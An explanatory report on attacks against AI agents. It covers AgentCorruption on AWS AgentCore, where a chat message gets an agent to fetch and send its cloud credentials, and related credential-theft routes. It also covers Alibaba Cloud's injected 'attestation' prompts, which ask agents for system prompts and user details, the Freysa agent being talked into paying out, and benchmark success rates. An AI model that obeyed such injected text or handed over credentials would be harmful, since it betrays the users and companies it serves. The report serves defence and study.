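The companies that used Drift had approved its access to their records, but an agent can also have broad permissions that nobody in the company chose, because a cloud platform may attach a default set when a developer deploys it. On 8 October 2026 Zenity Labs published AgentCorruption, an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore that depended on such a default. Anyone who could chat with one public agent could obtain its cloud credentials and use them to reach every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region. An account is one customer's space in Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and a region is a group of data centres in one part of the world.

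Zenity's researchers started from a public agent they had built themselves. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reports no known malicious use.

### The metadata service

An AgentCore agent needs credentials to call a language model and write to its own log. To get them, the agent's software sends a web request to a fixed address, 169.254.169.254, where a metadata service returns temporary credentials for the agent's execution role. The credentials expire within hours, and the software can then fetch new ones.

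The metadata service's address works only from inside the machine. On AgentCore, each session runs in its own microVM, a small virtual computer, as Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* explains. This keeps the code in one session away from the files in another. But AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code or actor inside the microVM can get the role's credentials by calling the address.

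An outside attacker therefore needs a program on the inside to make the request. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery and have dealt with it for years on ordinary web servers, where it usually requires a bug, such as a page that fetches any address a visitor supplies. If an agent has a web-request tool, the attacker doesn't need a bug, because the tool is designed to fetch addresses.

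### From a chat message to working credentials

Zenity built a simple agent with a development kit called Strands and gave it the kit's ready-made web-request tool. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *AgentCorruption* that when the researchers asked the agent in the chat to fetch the metadata and send it to their server, it did both. The attack also worked with a shell tool, which lets an agent run typed commands.

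The metadata included an access key ID, a secret key and a session token, which together work much like a username and password. The researchers copied these credentials to their own computer and confirmed with AWS that the credentials belonged to the agent's role. They then sent requests directly to AWS and no longer needed the agent, according to Eswar (2026) in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents*.

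Unlike the attacks on Copilot and Agentforce, which gave the attacker only the records that the model sent, AgentCorruption gave the attacker the credentials, so the rest of the attack resembled the Drift theft. A better-trained model might have refused the first message, but the requests that followed did not go through a model.

One successful attack on a simple agent doesn't show how often a model with careful instructions would comply. But the attacker could rephrase the request and try again in a new chat.

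Cutting off the agent's internet access would not have been a complete defence either. AWS says the metadata service works whatever network setting the customer chooses. In *Sandboxed to Compromised*, Sonrai Security looked at AgentCore's code interpreter, a sandbox where an agent runs code. The sandbox blocked access to some AWS services, so the role's permissions for those services were useless inside it, but Sonrai realised that someone who extracted the credentials could use the same permissions from outside. A public chat agent could presumably also send the three credential strings in a reply to whoever was talking to it, even if it couldn't contact any other server.

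### What the default role allowed

An execution role has a policy that lists permitted actions and the resources they apply to. AWS checks each request against the policy. Cornelißen reports that the default role covered AgentCore resources across the whole region instead of one agent's own, and lists the permissions Zenity used:

| Permission in the default role | What the researchers did with it |
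|---|---|
| `logs:DescribeLogGroups` | Listed the region's agents and memory stores |
| Read access to all container images | Downloaded other agents' source code and anything else packed with it |
| `InvokeAgentRuntime` | Called internal agents that the public should never reach |
| `ListActors`, `ListSessions`, `ListEvents` | Read private conversations between other agents and their users |
| `CreateEvent`, `DeleteEvent` | Altered conversation histories and long-term memory |
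| `GetSecretValue`, `GetResourceApiKey` | Retrieved API keys and OAuth secrets for connected services |

The permission to list log groups reveals only the names of logs, but AWS creates a log for each agent and puts the agent's identifier in the log's name. An attacker could therefore use the list to get the identifiers needed to call an agent or open its memory.

An agent's container image, the software package from which the platform starts it, can also reveal the identifier of its memory store. Unit 42, which studied a similar AgentCore role, downloaded another agent's image and found the identifier in a text file. With that identifier, an attacker could read or alter the agent's stored conversations. The role could download every image in the account, including those of software unrelated to agents.

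An attacker who calls another agent can also make use of that agent's permissions. An internal finance agent may be able to read accounts that the public agent can't, and it uses its own role to read them. Unit 42 found the same problem with code interpreters. Each interpreter can have its own role, and the role Unit 42 examined could run code in any interpreter in the account, so an attacker could look for the one with the most access and use that.

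The stored secrets extended the damage beyond AWS. Eswar notes that they were meant for connected tools, not for the agents. An attacker who copied an OAuth secret for a sales database could still use it there after the stolen AWS credentials expired, and the company would have to cancel it separately. The memories Zenity altered could also outlast the credentials, because they contained instructions for agents to fetch new orders from an attacker's web page before every answer.

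### What a role for one agent would have contained

Suppose the furniture shop runs three agents in one AWS account. Its support agent now answers customers in a public chat window, a finance agent pays suppliers, and a staff assistant answers questions about leave and salaries. The developer who deployed the support agent accepted the default role, which grants access the agent doesn't need. A stranger who steals that role's credentials can read the staff assistant's conversations about salaries, download the finance agent's code and get the key that agent uses for the accounting system.

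If the shop had written a separate role for the support agent, the policy might have allowed it only to call one model, write to one log, use one memory store and read the ticket system's key. The stranger could still have obtained the credentials with the same chat message. But AWS would have enforced a hard boundary, in Bargury's sense, by refusing any request made with them for the finance agent's image or the staff assistant's memory, whatever computer it came from.

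Cornelißen concludes that a narrow role limits the damage to the one agent. That damage can still be large, because a narrow role doesn't protect data that the agent itself needs. The public support agent's memory store may contain conversations with thousands of customers, and an attacker with the ticket system's key can get into that system.

The shop could also put the public agent in a separate AWS account. AWS pointed out in its response to Zenity that access from one account to another requires explicit authorisation, so the default role's access stopped at the account boundary. A separate account takes more administration, but it protects the other agents even if someone later gives the support agent's role too many permissions.

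### Authority that applies to every request

The execution role is an example of ambient authority, meaning permissions that apply automatically to whatever a program does. AWS explains on its security blog that the role's permissions apply to all of an agent's operations, and that a customer can't use the agent's configuration to narrow them for a single request. The support agent has the same permissions when it looks up a cracked table leg as when it follows a stranger's request for its credentials. Hardy's compiler had the same weakness, since its permission to write in its own directory applied to every file a user named.

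AWS suggests that the agent's software request a second set of temporary credentials for each task. These can carry a session policy, which further restricts what the credentials allow. The furniture shop's software could request credentials that open only one customer's record, use them to answer the ticket and let them expire.

This limits the harm from a bad tool call by the model, but it protects less well against credential theft. The metadata service still supplies the original role's credentials to anything in the microVM, and an attacker who steals them may be able to request the second set of credentials without the session policy. The original role therefore has to be narrow too, and AWS has to receive some evidence of who the user is before it issues credentials with wider permissions.

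According to Eswar, AWS advises that an execution role should have no more privileges than the people who use the agent. Anyone can use a public chat agent, so its role should allow nothing that the company would refuse to a stranger. The default role allowed far more than that. Many customised roles would too, because a support agent has to look up orders that a random visitor shouldn't see. The company then has to rely on the agent's own software to check which customer is asking.

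### Two reports and two different repairs

Zenity sent AWS separate reports about the metadata service and the default role. The dates here are Zenity's, as Cornelißen gives them.

Zenity reported the metadata access on 25 December 2025. From 14 February 2026, every newly deployed agent used only version 2 of the metadata service. Under version 2, a program must first send a PUT request, a type normally used to submit data, to receive a session token, then include that token in a header of its next request. This stops many forged requests because the attacker often controls the address but not the request type or the headers.

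An agent with a shell tool can carry out both steps, so version 2 made the theft harder without preventing it. Agents deployed before February may also need attention. Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime* tells customers to check that their agents require version 2, and rates the risk as medium.

Zenity reported the default role on 12 January 2026. AWS told Zenity on 25 February that it was working on the cause. On 12 April AWS closed the first report, about metadata, as "informative". Zenity tested the role again on 22 June and found the same permissions. On 29 September it found that AWS had removed the role's permissions to call other agents, read private conversations and retrieve secrets from Secrets Manager, AWS's store for keys and passwords. AWS had also narrowed other permissions.

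Zenity doesn't know when AWS made the change, but it came between five and eight and a half months after the report about the role. Until then, a company was protected only if it had written its own role. Spcnet.it mentions only the December report and says AWS corrected the problem before publication, which is true but leaves out that one change came in February and the other much later.

The new default may not protect companies that deployed agents earlier. Each running agent's permissions depend on the policy attached to it, and changing a default often affects only roles created afterwards. Developers may also have added permissions of their own.

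Unit 42 had also reported a similar problem to AWS on 17 November 2025, before Zenity's first report. The problem was in the role created by AgentCore's starter toolkit, which lets a developer deploy an agent with a single command. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* describes how the toolkit can create this execution role automatically. Unit 42 found that the role could reach other agents throughout the account and called the result "Agent God Mode". Its findings became public in April 2026, according to Aviatrix, a cloud security company.

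The toolkit's role and the one Zenity tested share many permissions. Both let an agent download other agents' images, call other agents and read their memory. They may be the same role, but AWS's web console also creates roles for new agents, so they may be two defaults with similar faults.

### Expected behaviour or a vulnerability

AWS told CSO Online and The Next Web that Zenity had shown "expected and documented behavior", Cornelißen reports. Zenity disagreed, saying that "the isolation failure is at the platform level, not the tool level". It argued that any tool able to send outbound traffic could reach the metadata service, so removing one tool wouldn't solve the problem.

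AWS has the better argument about the metadata service. Agents need credentials, AWS's ordinary cloud servers have supplied them this way for years, and the documentation already included the warning when AgentCore was in preview. The microVM also kept sessions apart, as intended. Zenity reached other agents through AWS's normal interfaces, without breaking out of the microVM.

Unlike an ordinary server, which sends requests that the company's programmers decided on, an agent sends requests that a model generates in response to a stranger's message. A warning that "any code or actor" can get the credentials is accurate, but a developer could easily take it to mean only malicious code and overlook the risk from a chat message.

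AWS's position on the default role is weaker. It told Unit 42 that roles created automatically by the toolkit "should never be used in a production system", but added a warning to the documentation only after Unit 42's report. AWS's *runtime security best practices* now advises customers not to use policies generated by its command-line tools. Developers often put a working trial into production without rebuilding its permissions, so some were bound to keep the default role.

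AWS's repair also suggests that the old default permissions were too broad. If AWS could remove the power to call other agents and read their conversations, an ordinary agent presumably didn't need it. Spcnet.it found no CVE number for AgentCorruption, which fits AWS's view that it was not a vulnerability. Without a CVE number, a security team searching a vulnerability catalogue would not find the problem.

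### BeyondTrust's routes to the same credentials

BeyondTrust, which sells software for managing privileged access, has published several findings about AgentCore, including one about `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand`. This AWS permission lets its holder run commands inside an agent's microVM with full administrative rights. BeyondTrust used it to call the metadata service and read the execution role's credentials. The command runs alongside the agent without passing through the model, so the agent's safeguards don't apply.

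The attacker needs an identity in the company's AWS account, so the threat comes from insiders and people with stolen employee credentials, not from strangers in a chat window. But the permission is easy to acquire because it is included in BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess, a ready-made policy that AWS tells customers to attach for people who manage AgentCore through its web console. Someone with this policy who can't read payroll records directly may be able to get the permissions of an agent that can. Agents that require a signed web token from the caller, instead of an AWS identity, reject the command.

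BeyondTrust found the same credential arrangement in AgentCore's code interpreter and its remote-controlled browser. The researchers' browser demonstration also got past the protection in version 2 of the metadata service, which requires a PUT request to obtain a token. A web page in the browser can't send that request, but the researchers controlled the browser from outside. They intercepted its ordinary request, changed the type to PUT and added the resulting token to the next request. The metadata service then returned the credentials.

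Customers can create code interpreters and browsers without an execution role when these tools don't need AWS access, which leaves no credentials in their microVMs to steal. Agents must have a role, so BeyondTrust recommends limiting that role to the permissions the agent uses.

In late September 2026, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported two flaws in AgentCore's development kit that could let attackers run commands in a sandbox. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that in BeyondTrust's research, the name of a software package was enough to reach an agent's AWS credentials. Engineers can patch such flaws, but a patch closes one way into the microVM and leaves the role's permissions as broad as before.

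BeyondTrust also found that the code interpreter's "Sandbox" mode still allowed DNS lookups, the route that SalesBleed used. VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* reports that the researchers could use these lookups to send data out and commands in. AWS had described the mode as "complete isolation with no external access", and its documentation now says "limited external network access". This flaw involved an outbound channel rather than shared permissions, but a developer who believed the old description would have had less reason to limit the permissions of the sandbox's role.

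These findings support Zenity's account of how credentials leave a microVM. They are weaker evidence that one agent can take over others, because BeyondTrust's main attack targets whichever agent the attacker's AWS identity can already reach. Unit 42's work on the starter toolkit's role is better evidence for such takeovers.

### Signs of a stolen role

BeyondTrust warns that AWS's main audit log, CloudTrail, doesn't record the commands used in its attacks unless the customer turns on extra logging. Even then, it records who ran a command and when, but not the command's text. AWS automatically creates a separate log for agents that contains the text, and a security team can search it for the metadata service's address. The browser keeps no comparable record of what happens inside a session.

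Stolen credentials may be easier to notice when the thief uses them. Elastic's detection rule *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* raises an alert when an agent's role calls an AWS service for the first time. Agents normally use only a few services, so a request to Secrets Manager stands out. Zenity's check of whose credentials it had taken would probably have triggered the rule too. But a thief who skipped that check and only read other agents' conversations would probably not have triggered it, because reading them uses AgentCore, which the role called every day.

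### Rogue Agent in Google's Dialogflow CX

Varonis, the company behind SearchLeak, found a flaw with a similar outcome in Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building chat agents, and called it Rogue Agent. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, reports that an attacker with one permission to edit an agent could take over every other agent in the same project. A project groups a customer's Google Cloud resources and is roughly equivalent here to an AWS account.

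AgentCorruption began with a public chat, while Rogue Agent required an attacker who could already edit an agent, such as an employee or someone with an employee's stolen login. Rogue Agent is therefore harder for strangers to exploit, but it is still serious for a company that lets different teams edit their own agents, because a junior developer with control of one chatbot could gain control of all of them.

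The two cases show that Amazon and Google customers could have agents that looked separate, each with its own name, users and purpose, while an attacker who controlled one could reach the rest. Broad default roles may not have been the cause in both clouds, because agents can also affect each other when a platform runs their code in a shared environment. Separating the environments fixes that problem.

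## Injected instructions found on the open web

In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud computing provider, acknowledged that it had sent AI agents instructions to hand over details of their users' computers. A customer noticed the instructions by accident. They came from a commercial service in normal use, whereas security researchers staged most of the known injections against company agents as tests.

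### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to AI agents

An Alibaba Cloud customer, a developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX, had an agent look up servers, databases and bills with the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, on the night before 1 December, many calls began to fail. Some returned 7,153 bytes of English text instead of an answer, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

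The text, addressed to the agent, described its source as an "analysis proxy" that needed an "attestation" from the client. The attestation had to include the computer's login name, the email address the developer used for code, the computer's public IP address and the name of the AI model. It also had to include the agent's task, instructions and list of tools, which together make up most of a system prompt.

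Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* that the text pointed the agent to a settings file for Anthropic's Claude as one place to find the model's name. Developers often keep keys in such files, so an agent that opened it might also have copied credentials into its context. According to the text, an agent that didn't comply would be refused as unclassified, and one that did would receive a code to unlock further requests.

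The developer sent nothing and tried to find where the text came from. He repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate, which was Alibaba's own, and he found no sign that anyone had tampered with his connection. The text appeared only when a request carried the exact string that identifies version 3.3.4 of the command-line tool. It appeared even without an access key, and a small change to the string brought back ordinary errors. These checks suggest that the text came from Alibaba's servers, but he ran them on only one computer, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result.

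The identifying string shows which tool sent a request, but not whether a person or an agent is using the tool. Alibaba's text was therefore written for agents in general, and the server apparently had no reliable way to identify them.

Alibaba answered on 2 December through its customer service account on Weibo, a Chinese social network. It said that a user's very frequent calls through an agent had triggered an anti-abuse measure, and that it would use the information only for security. It also said that in future it would act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and that its countermeasures would "no longer be returned as prompts".

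This leaves a gap, because the developer could trigger the text with a single request. His earlier hour of heavy use may have marked him out. James Kettle of the security company PortSwigger published almost the same text, with the same error code, about 40 minutes before the developer's calls began to fail. Kettle's AI testing tool had received it from a website he was examining under a private bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws. Cornelißen reports that nobody has confirmed a link between the two incidents.

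Alibaba had some reason to worry about automated clients. In October, *AI Agents Linked to Tencent Cloud Probed Alibaba's Amap, Researchers Say* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported more than 2,600 attempts by AI agents on Alibaba's map service. But a provider that suspects abuse can slow a client down or refuse its requests without having the client's agent read local files, which the user had never agreed to.

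A company's usual precautions would have done little here. The agent was supposed to contact Alibaba, and the address for returning the data was on the same Alibaba domain. A list of permitted domains would therefore have allowed the request, as Copilot's list allowed Teams and Bing. The text also arrived as a tool result from a supplier the company had chosen, and many developers would not consider such a result untrusted.

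### Surveys of hostile text on web pages

Alibaba operated the service that carried the injection. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that site owners, contributors and adversaries can all embed instructions in web pages. Surveys of the public web have found many different motives for doing so.

Google (2026) published one such survey on 23 April. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month, for wording patterns known from earlier injections. Most matches were false alarms from research papers, blog posts and security articles that quote injections to explain them. According to SecurityWeek, the team used Google's Gemini model and then human reviewers to remove these.

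Many of the remaining injections were harmless. Some were pranks, and others gave visiting agents helpful guidance or tried to keep them away. Some site owners wanted AI systems to rank or describe them favourably. A smaller share were malicious attempts to steal data or do damage. These included commands to delete every file on the user's machine, but Google thought those commands were unlikely to work.

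Most news reports repeated the finding that the malicious category grew 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. If that pace held, the number would roughly triple in a year, but three months are too short to establish a trend. The increase is also relative, so it would be the same whether the count rose from 100 pages to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. Some of the increase may come from changes in which pages the archive collected.

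Google's remarks on the quality of the attacks are more informative than the percentage. Its researchers saw few advanced attacks and little use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. Google concluded that attackers had not yet used this research at scale. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's researchers describing mostly individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks.

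But the method could have missed the more capable attackers, because a search for known patterns finds wording that someone has used before. The EchoLeak email read like a colleague's request and never mentioned AI, so it might not have matched any of the patterns. Google also left social media for a separate study, although people had already seen injections there. And a public archive contains no private mailboxes, support tickets or sales leads, where a company's agents receive most of their text from strangers.

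Forcepoint, which sells data security software, also examined injections on web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Forcepoint's findings with Google's. The most common ways to hide an instruction were to shrink the text to a single pixel, make it almost transparent or mark it as hidden in the page's code. Other injections were in comments in the page's source or in its metadata, which reach a model only if the agent's software passes them on.

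Neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". That is possible, but pranksters copying an example from the same blog post would also leave identical text on unrelated sites.

### Twenty-one incidents, sorted by stage

Another way to judge the threat is to collect known attacks and ask how far each one went. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, did this for 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They argue that prompt injection has become a way of delivering malicious software, which they call promptware, and they divide an attack into seven stages:

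1. Initial access, when the hostile text enters the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation, when the text gets the model past its safety training or instructions.
3. Reconnaissance, when the injected text makes the model find out what files and tools it has.
4. Persistence, when the text survives to affect later sessions.
5. Command and control, when the attacker can send new instructions to the compromised agent.
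6. Lateral movement, when the attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
7. Action on the objective, such as data theft.

Twenty-one of the 36 date from 2025 or January 2026. Of these, one attack had two stages, five had three, nine had four and six had five. No attack had more than five. Seven of the 21 were against coding assistants and six against enterprise tools:

| Enterprise attack | Target | Stages |
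|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 4 |
| ForcedLeak | Salesforce Agentforce | 4 |
| GeminiJack | Google Gemini Enterprise | 4 |
| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT | 5 |
| Reprompt | Microsoft Copilot | 5 |
| Notion AI exfiltration | Notion AI | 3 |

GeminiJack resembled EchoLeak in that an outsider only had to share a document or calendar invitation for Gemini to leak company data. Reprompt, like the later SearchLeak, began with a link that contained a prompt. It then made Copilot fetch new instructions from the attacker's server. Only one other attack among the 36 gave the attacker this kind of remote control through prompts alone.

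The three attacks from 2023 had two or three stages each, and Brodt and colleagues see steady growth in the number of stages since then. Part of that growth depends on their definition of persistence, which includes attacks whose text sits in an email, document or database record until the software retrieves it. Six of the twelve persistent attacks since 2025, including EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and GeminiJack, count as persistent only for this reason. Without the persistence stage, these three attacks would have had three stages each, the same as the 2023 attacks on Bing Chat. The growth is more convincing for attacks such as ZombieAgent, which wrote rules into the assistant's long-term memory.

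The paper's abstract reports at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, and its table shows 22 over the whole period. These totals are easy to misquote because the paper also covers 21 incidents since 2025, 15 of which had four or more stages according to the table.

The stages of the attacks in the collection show how much an attacker could achieve against products that companies were already using. A five-stage attack may still do less harm than a three-stage one. The collection can't show how common attacks are, because its cases were chosen for their prominence, and a case becomes prominent when researchers and journalists write about it.

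### From planted text to lost data

These sources measure different things, which fall into four levels of evidence, from lowest to highest: someone has planted hostile text where an agent might find it, an agent has read the text, the agent has obeyed it, and someone has lost data or money as a result. A scan of archived web pages can establish only the first, while a researcher's demonstration can reach all four but with no real data or money at stake.

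| Case | Planted | Read by an agent | Obeyed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious pages in Google's scan | Yes | Scan can't show | Scan can't show | Scan can't show |
| Alibaba Cloud's error responses | Yes | Yes | No known case | None known |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons | Yes | When a user clicked | Varied by assistant | None sought |
| Recruitment bot on Twitter, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
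| Freysa, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | $47,000 |
| The six enterprise attacks | By researchers | In tests | In tests | Test data only |

Freysa was an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet. Its creators had set it up as a public contest with the money as the prize. In November 2024 the winner, typing directly to the agent and posing as an administrator, persuaded it to pay out about $47,000. Brodt and colleagues call this the first real financial impact of promptware, though it was hardly a theft from a company.

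Cornelißen mentions another case, involving ARTEX, a framework that uses AI to run penetration tests (attempts to break into systems). ARTEX labelled the output of its tools as untrusted, but the model still carried out an injected command. This fits the evidence that labels alone don't reliably control how a model treats text.

There is therefore much less evidence above the first level. Google's scan of Common Crawl found many planted instructions, but far fewer published cases involve an agent known to have read one outside a test, and even fewer involve an agent that obeyed one. Freysa is the only case in this table that led to a real loss. The companies hit by the Salesloft Drift theft lost confidential records, but the thieves used stolen tokens and did not need injection.

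Two explanations fit this pattern. Attackers may have had little reason to learn a new method while stolen tokens and passwords worked so well, which agrees with Google's finding that few had adopted the published techniques. Or injections may have succeeded without anyone recognising them.

### Why successful attacks could go unrecorded

The developer in the Alibaba case discovered the injected text because it replaced the answers he needed and stopped his work. If the server had returned the normal answers with the same instructions underneath, he might never have looked. An attacker who wants data has good reason to let the agent finish its task, as the attackers did in Unit 42's and Zenity's demonstrations.

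When an agent emails records to a stranger, as in ShareLeak, an investigator may not be able to recognise the theft from the email log alone. The investigator also needs the agent's transcript, including the text the agent read before it sent the email. A company that doesn't keep transcripts can confirm that data left but may blame a careless employee or a software error.

Suppliers often know more than their customers but don't always publish it. Alibaba has not said whether any agent sent it data, and Cornelißen found no security advisory. Salesforce had not issued a CVE number for PipeLeak when Capsule announced it, and AgentCorruption doesn't seem to have one either. When a supplier fixes a flaw on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so the supplier has less need to issue a CVE number.

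A CVE entry describes a flaw in a product, whether or not anyone has exploited it, so more CVE numbers would still not provide a count of thefts. CVE entries also don't suit a case like Alibaba's, in which the provider sent the instructions on purpose and no software malfunctioned.

Many of the reports, however, come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe, so these companies have a commercial reason to emphasise rising percentages or hints of organised crime. Forcepoint's remark about organised tooling deserves caution for this reason. Google also sells security services, and SecurityWeek reports that Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication. Google's finding that most injections were crude is more credible because it doesn't help sell those services.

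For the Alibaba case, Cornelißen advises companies to search their agent transcripts and network logs from late November for distinctive terms in the injected text, such as "attestation" and the error code `CLIENT_UNCLASSIFIED`. A match would show that an agent received the instructions, and the next entries in the transcript would show whether the agent opened the settings file or sent anything back.

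## Experiments on how often models obey injected instructions

To measure how often agents carry out injected instructions, researchers give an agent an ordinary task, put a hostile instruction in something it will read, and record whether it does what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Published rates for recent models range from zero to more than 90 percent, and much of that range comes from differences between the tests.

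### What the rate depends on

Suppose a tester sends the furniture shop's support agent 100 tickets, each with a hidden request for other customers' addresses. If the agent sends out addresses in response to six of them, the attack success rate is 6 percent. A different tester could get a very different rate from the same agent.

Experiments differ in how they define a successful attack. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, ran each trial with both a clean and a poisoned web page. They counted a success only if the agent kept a secret in the clean run and leaked it in the poisoned run, which excludes leaks that would have happened anyway. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, planted credentials with unique markers and searched for them in nine output channels, including replies, outgoing messages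 and logs. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSafetyBench*, wrote a separate checking program for each of 155 cases, so the result depends on what the agent left behind rather than on another model's opinion.

How often an injection succeeds also depends on the attacker's goal. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which the attacker can't see the user's conversation, so the injected text has to extract sensitive details from whatever conversation it appears in. This is harder than making a model misbehave in some general way.

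The measured success rate can depend heavily on the strength of the attack. Google argues that weak attacks reveal little about a system's susceptibility, so its testers use a second model to propose injections and score them against the target. NIST demonstrated the effect of attack strength in January 2025 with an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model long since replaced. The strongest attack in an existing public benchmark succeeded 11 percent of the time, while the strongest new attack, developed for that model, succeeded 81 percent of the time. Trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent.

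Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also used attacks that adapt to their target. One method generates many injections, tests them and refines the promising ones until one works. Training helped lower its success rate in an email scenario, which SecurityWeek reported as 99.8 percent against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 percent against Gemini 2.5.

A model's vulnerability can also depend on the tools it is using. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempted attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time.

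Niu and colleagues found that the software around a model can also affect how often attacks succeed. They ran 406 attack tasks on three versions of a personal agent platform. Attacks against GPT-5.4 succeeded in 70 percent of tasks on the standard platform, OpenClaw, and in 22 percent on a hardened version. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 stayed near 22 percent on all three versions. These rates cover tampered memory and malicious add-ons as well as prompt injection. Attacks using one type of add-on, which runs as part of the platform itself, succeeded every time on the unhardened versions, whichever model the agent used.

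Because many factors affect whether a model obeys injected instructions, a comparison is most informative when the tester changes one factor at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an adaptive method for isolating single variables, drawn from a study of 14 models.

### Results for current models

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark released in late 2026 by the security company PromptArmor, covers 22 models, including several of the newest. PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, an existing benchmark of professional work, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real systems. For example, an agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy, using materials that contain hostile text meant to make it leak data, install ransomware or tamper with a system.

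| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

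The average was 34.9 percent across the 21 models in the original test, which did not include Gemini 4 Carbon. Newer models usually did better than older ones from the same developer, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3.

The percentages and margins would fit about 210 runs per model, perhaps 42 scenarios with five runs each. Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4 percent would then mean five successful attacks. The ranges for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap, so the test can't establish which is more resistant. If the runs repeated scenarios, the true uncertainty is probably larger than the margins, because five runs of one scenario provide less information than one run each of five different scenarios.

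PromptArmor has a commercial interest in reporting high attack success rates, because companies worried by them are potential customers. It advertises the benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models from every provider. The results may still be correct, and a useful test needs strong attacks. But PromptArmor chose its attacks because they work, so the rates do not apply to the crude injections that Google found on ordinary web pages.

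Model developers have the opposite incentive. They publish their own results in system cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities and safety tests released alongside it. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that read Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41 percent of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. The testers made 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

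In tests that Anthropic published in May 2026, attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent without extra safeguards succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts when the model reasoned before acting, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic's safeguards reduced that rate to 0.5 percent. With the safeguards on and reasoning off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. A company that builds its own browser agent therefore needs to know which of these safeguards it will have.

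OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5, reported in the model's April 2026 system card, covered only known attacks on connected services. For GPT-5.6, the company used GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find new attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results from an August update. The largest version, Sol, failed about 0.05 percent of the time when the attack was in the user's own message. When the attack was in emails, web pages, files or tool results, Sol's average failure rate was 3.77 percent, about 75 times as high, and the rates for the two other versions, Terra and Luna, were slightly lower than Sol's. The rate for these indirect attacks is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' tickets.

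PromptArmor's attacks on the same Sol model succeeded 33.3 percent of the time, nearly nine times as often as OpenAI's indirect attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli's poisoned tool descriptions worked only 0.4 percent of the time against Claude Fable 5, while PromptArmor's attacks worked 10 percent of the time against its successor, Fable 5.2. The tests used different tasks, attacks and definitions of success, so these figures don't contradict each other. But a company can't treat any of them as the chance that its own agent will leak data, a point TechRepublic also makes about OpenAI's percentages.

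### What happens when an attacker tries again

A rate of 0.5 percent per attempt sounds low, but an attacker can send more than one email. If every attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of success, it has a 99.5 percent chance of failure. The chance that 500 independent attempts all fail is 0.995 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 8 percent. The attacker therefore has about a 92 percent chance of at least one success:

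1 − (1 − 0.005)^500 ≈ 0.92

On the same assumption, the attacker has an even chance of success after about 138 attempts. A public form that accepts thousands of entries a day would allow that many attempts within a day.

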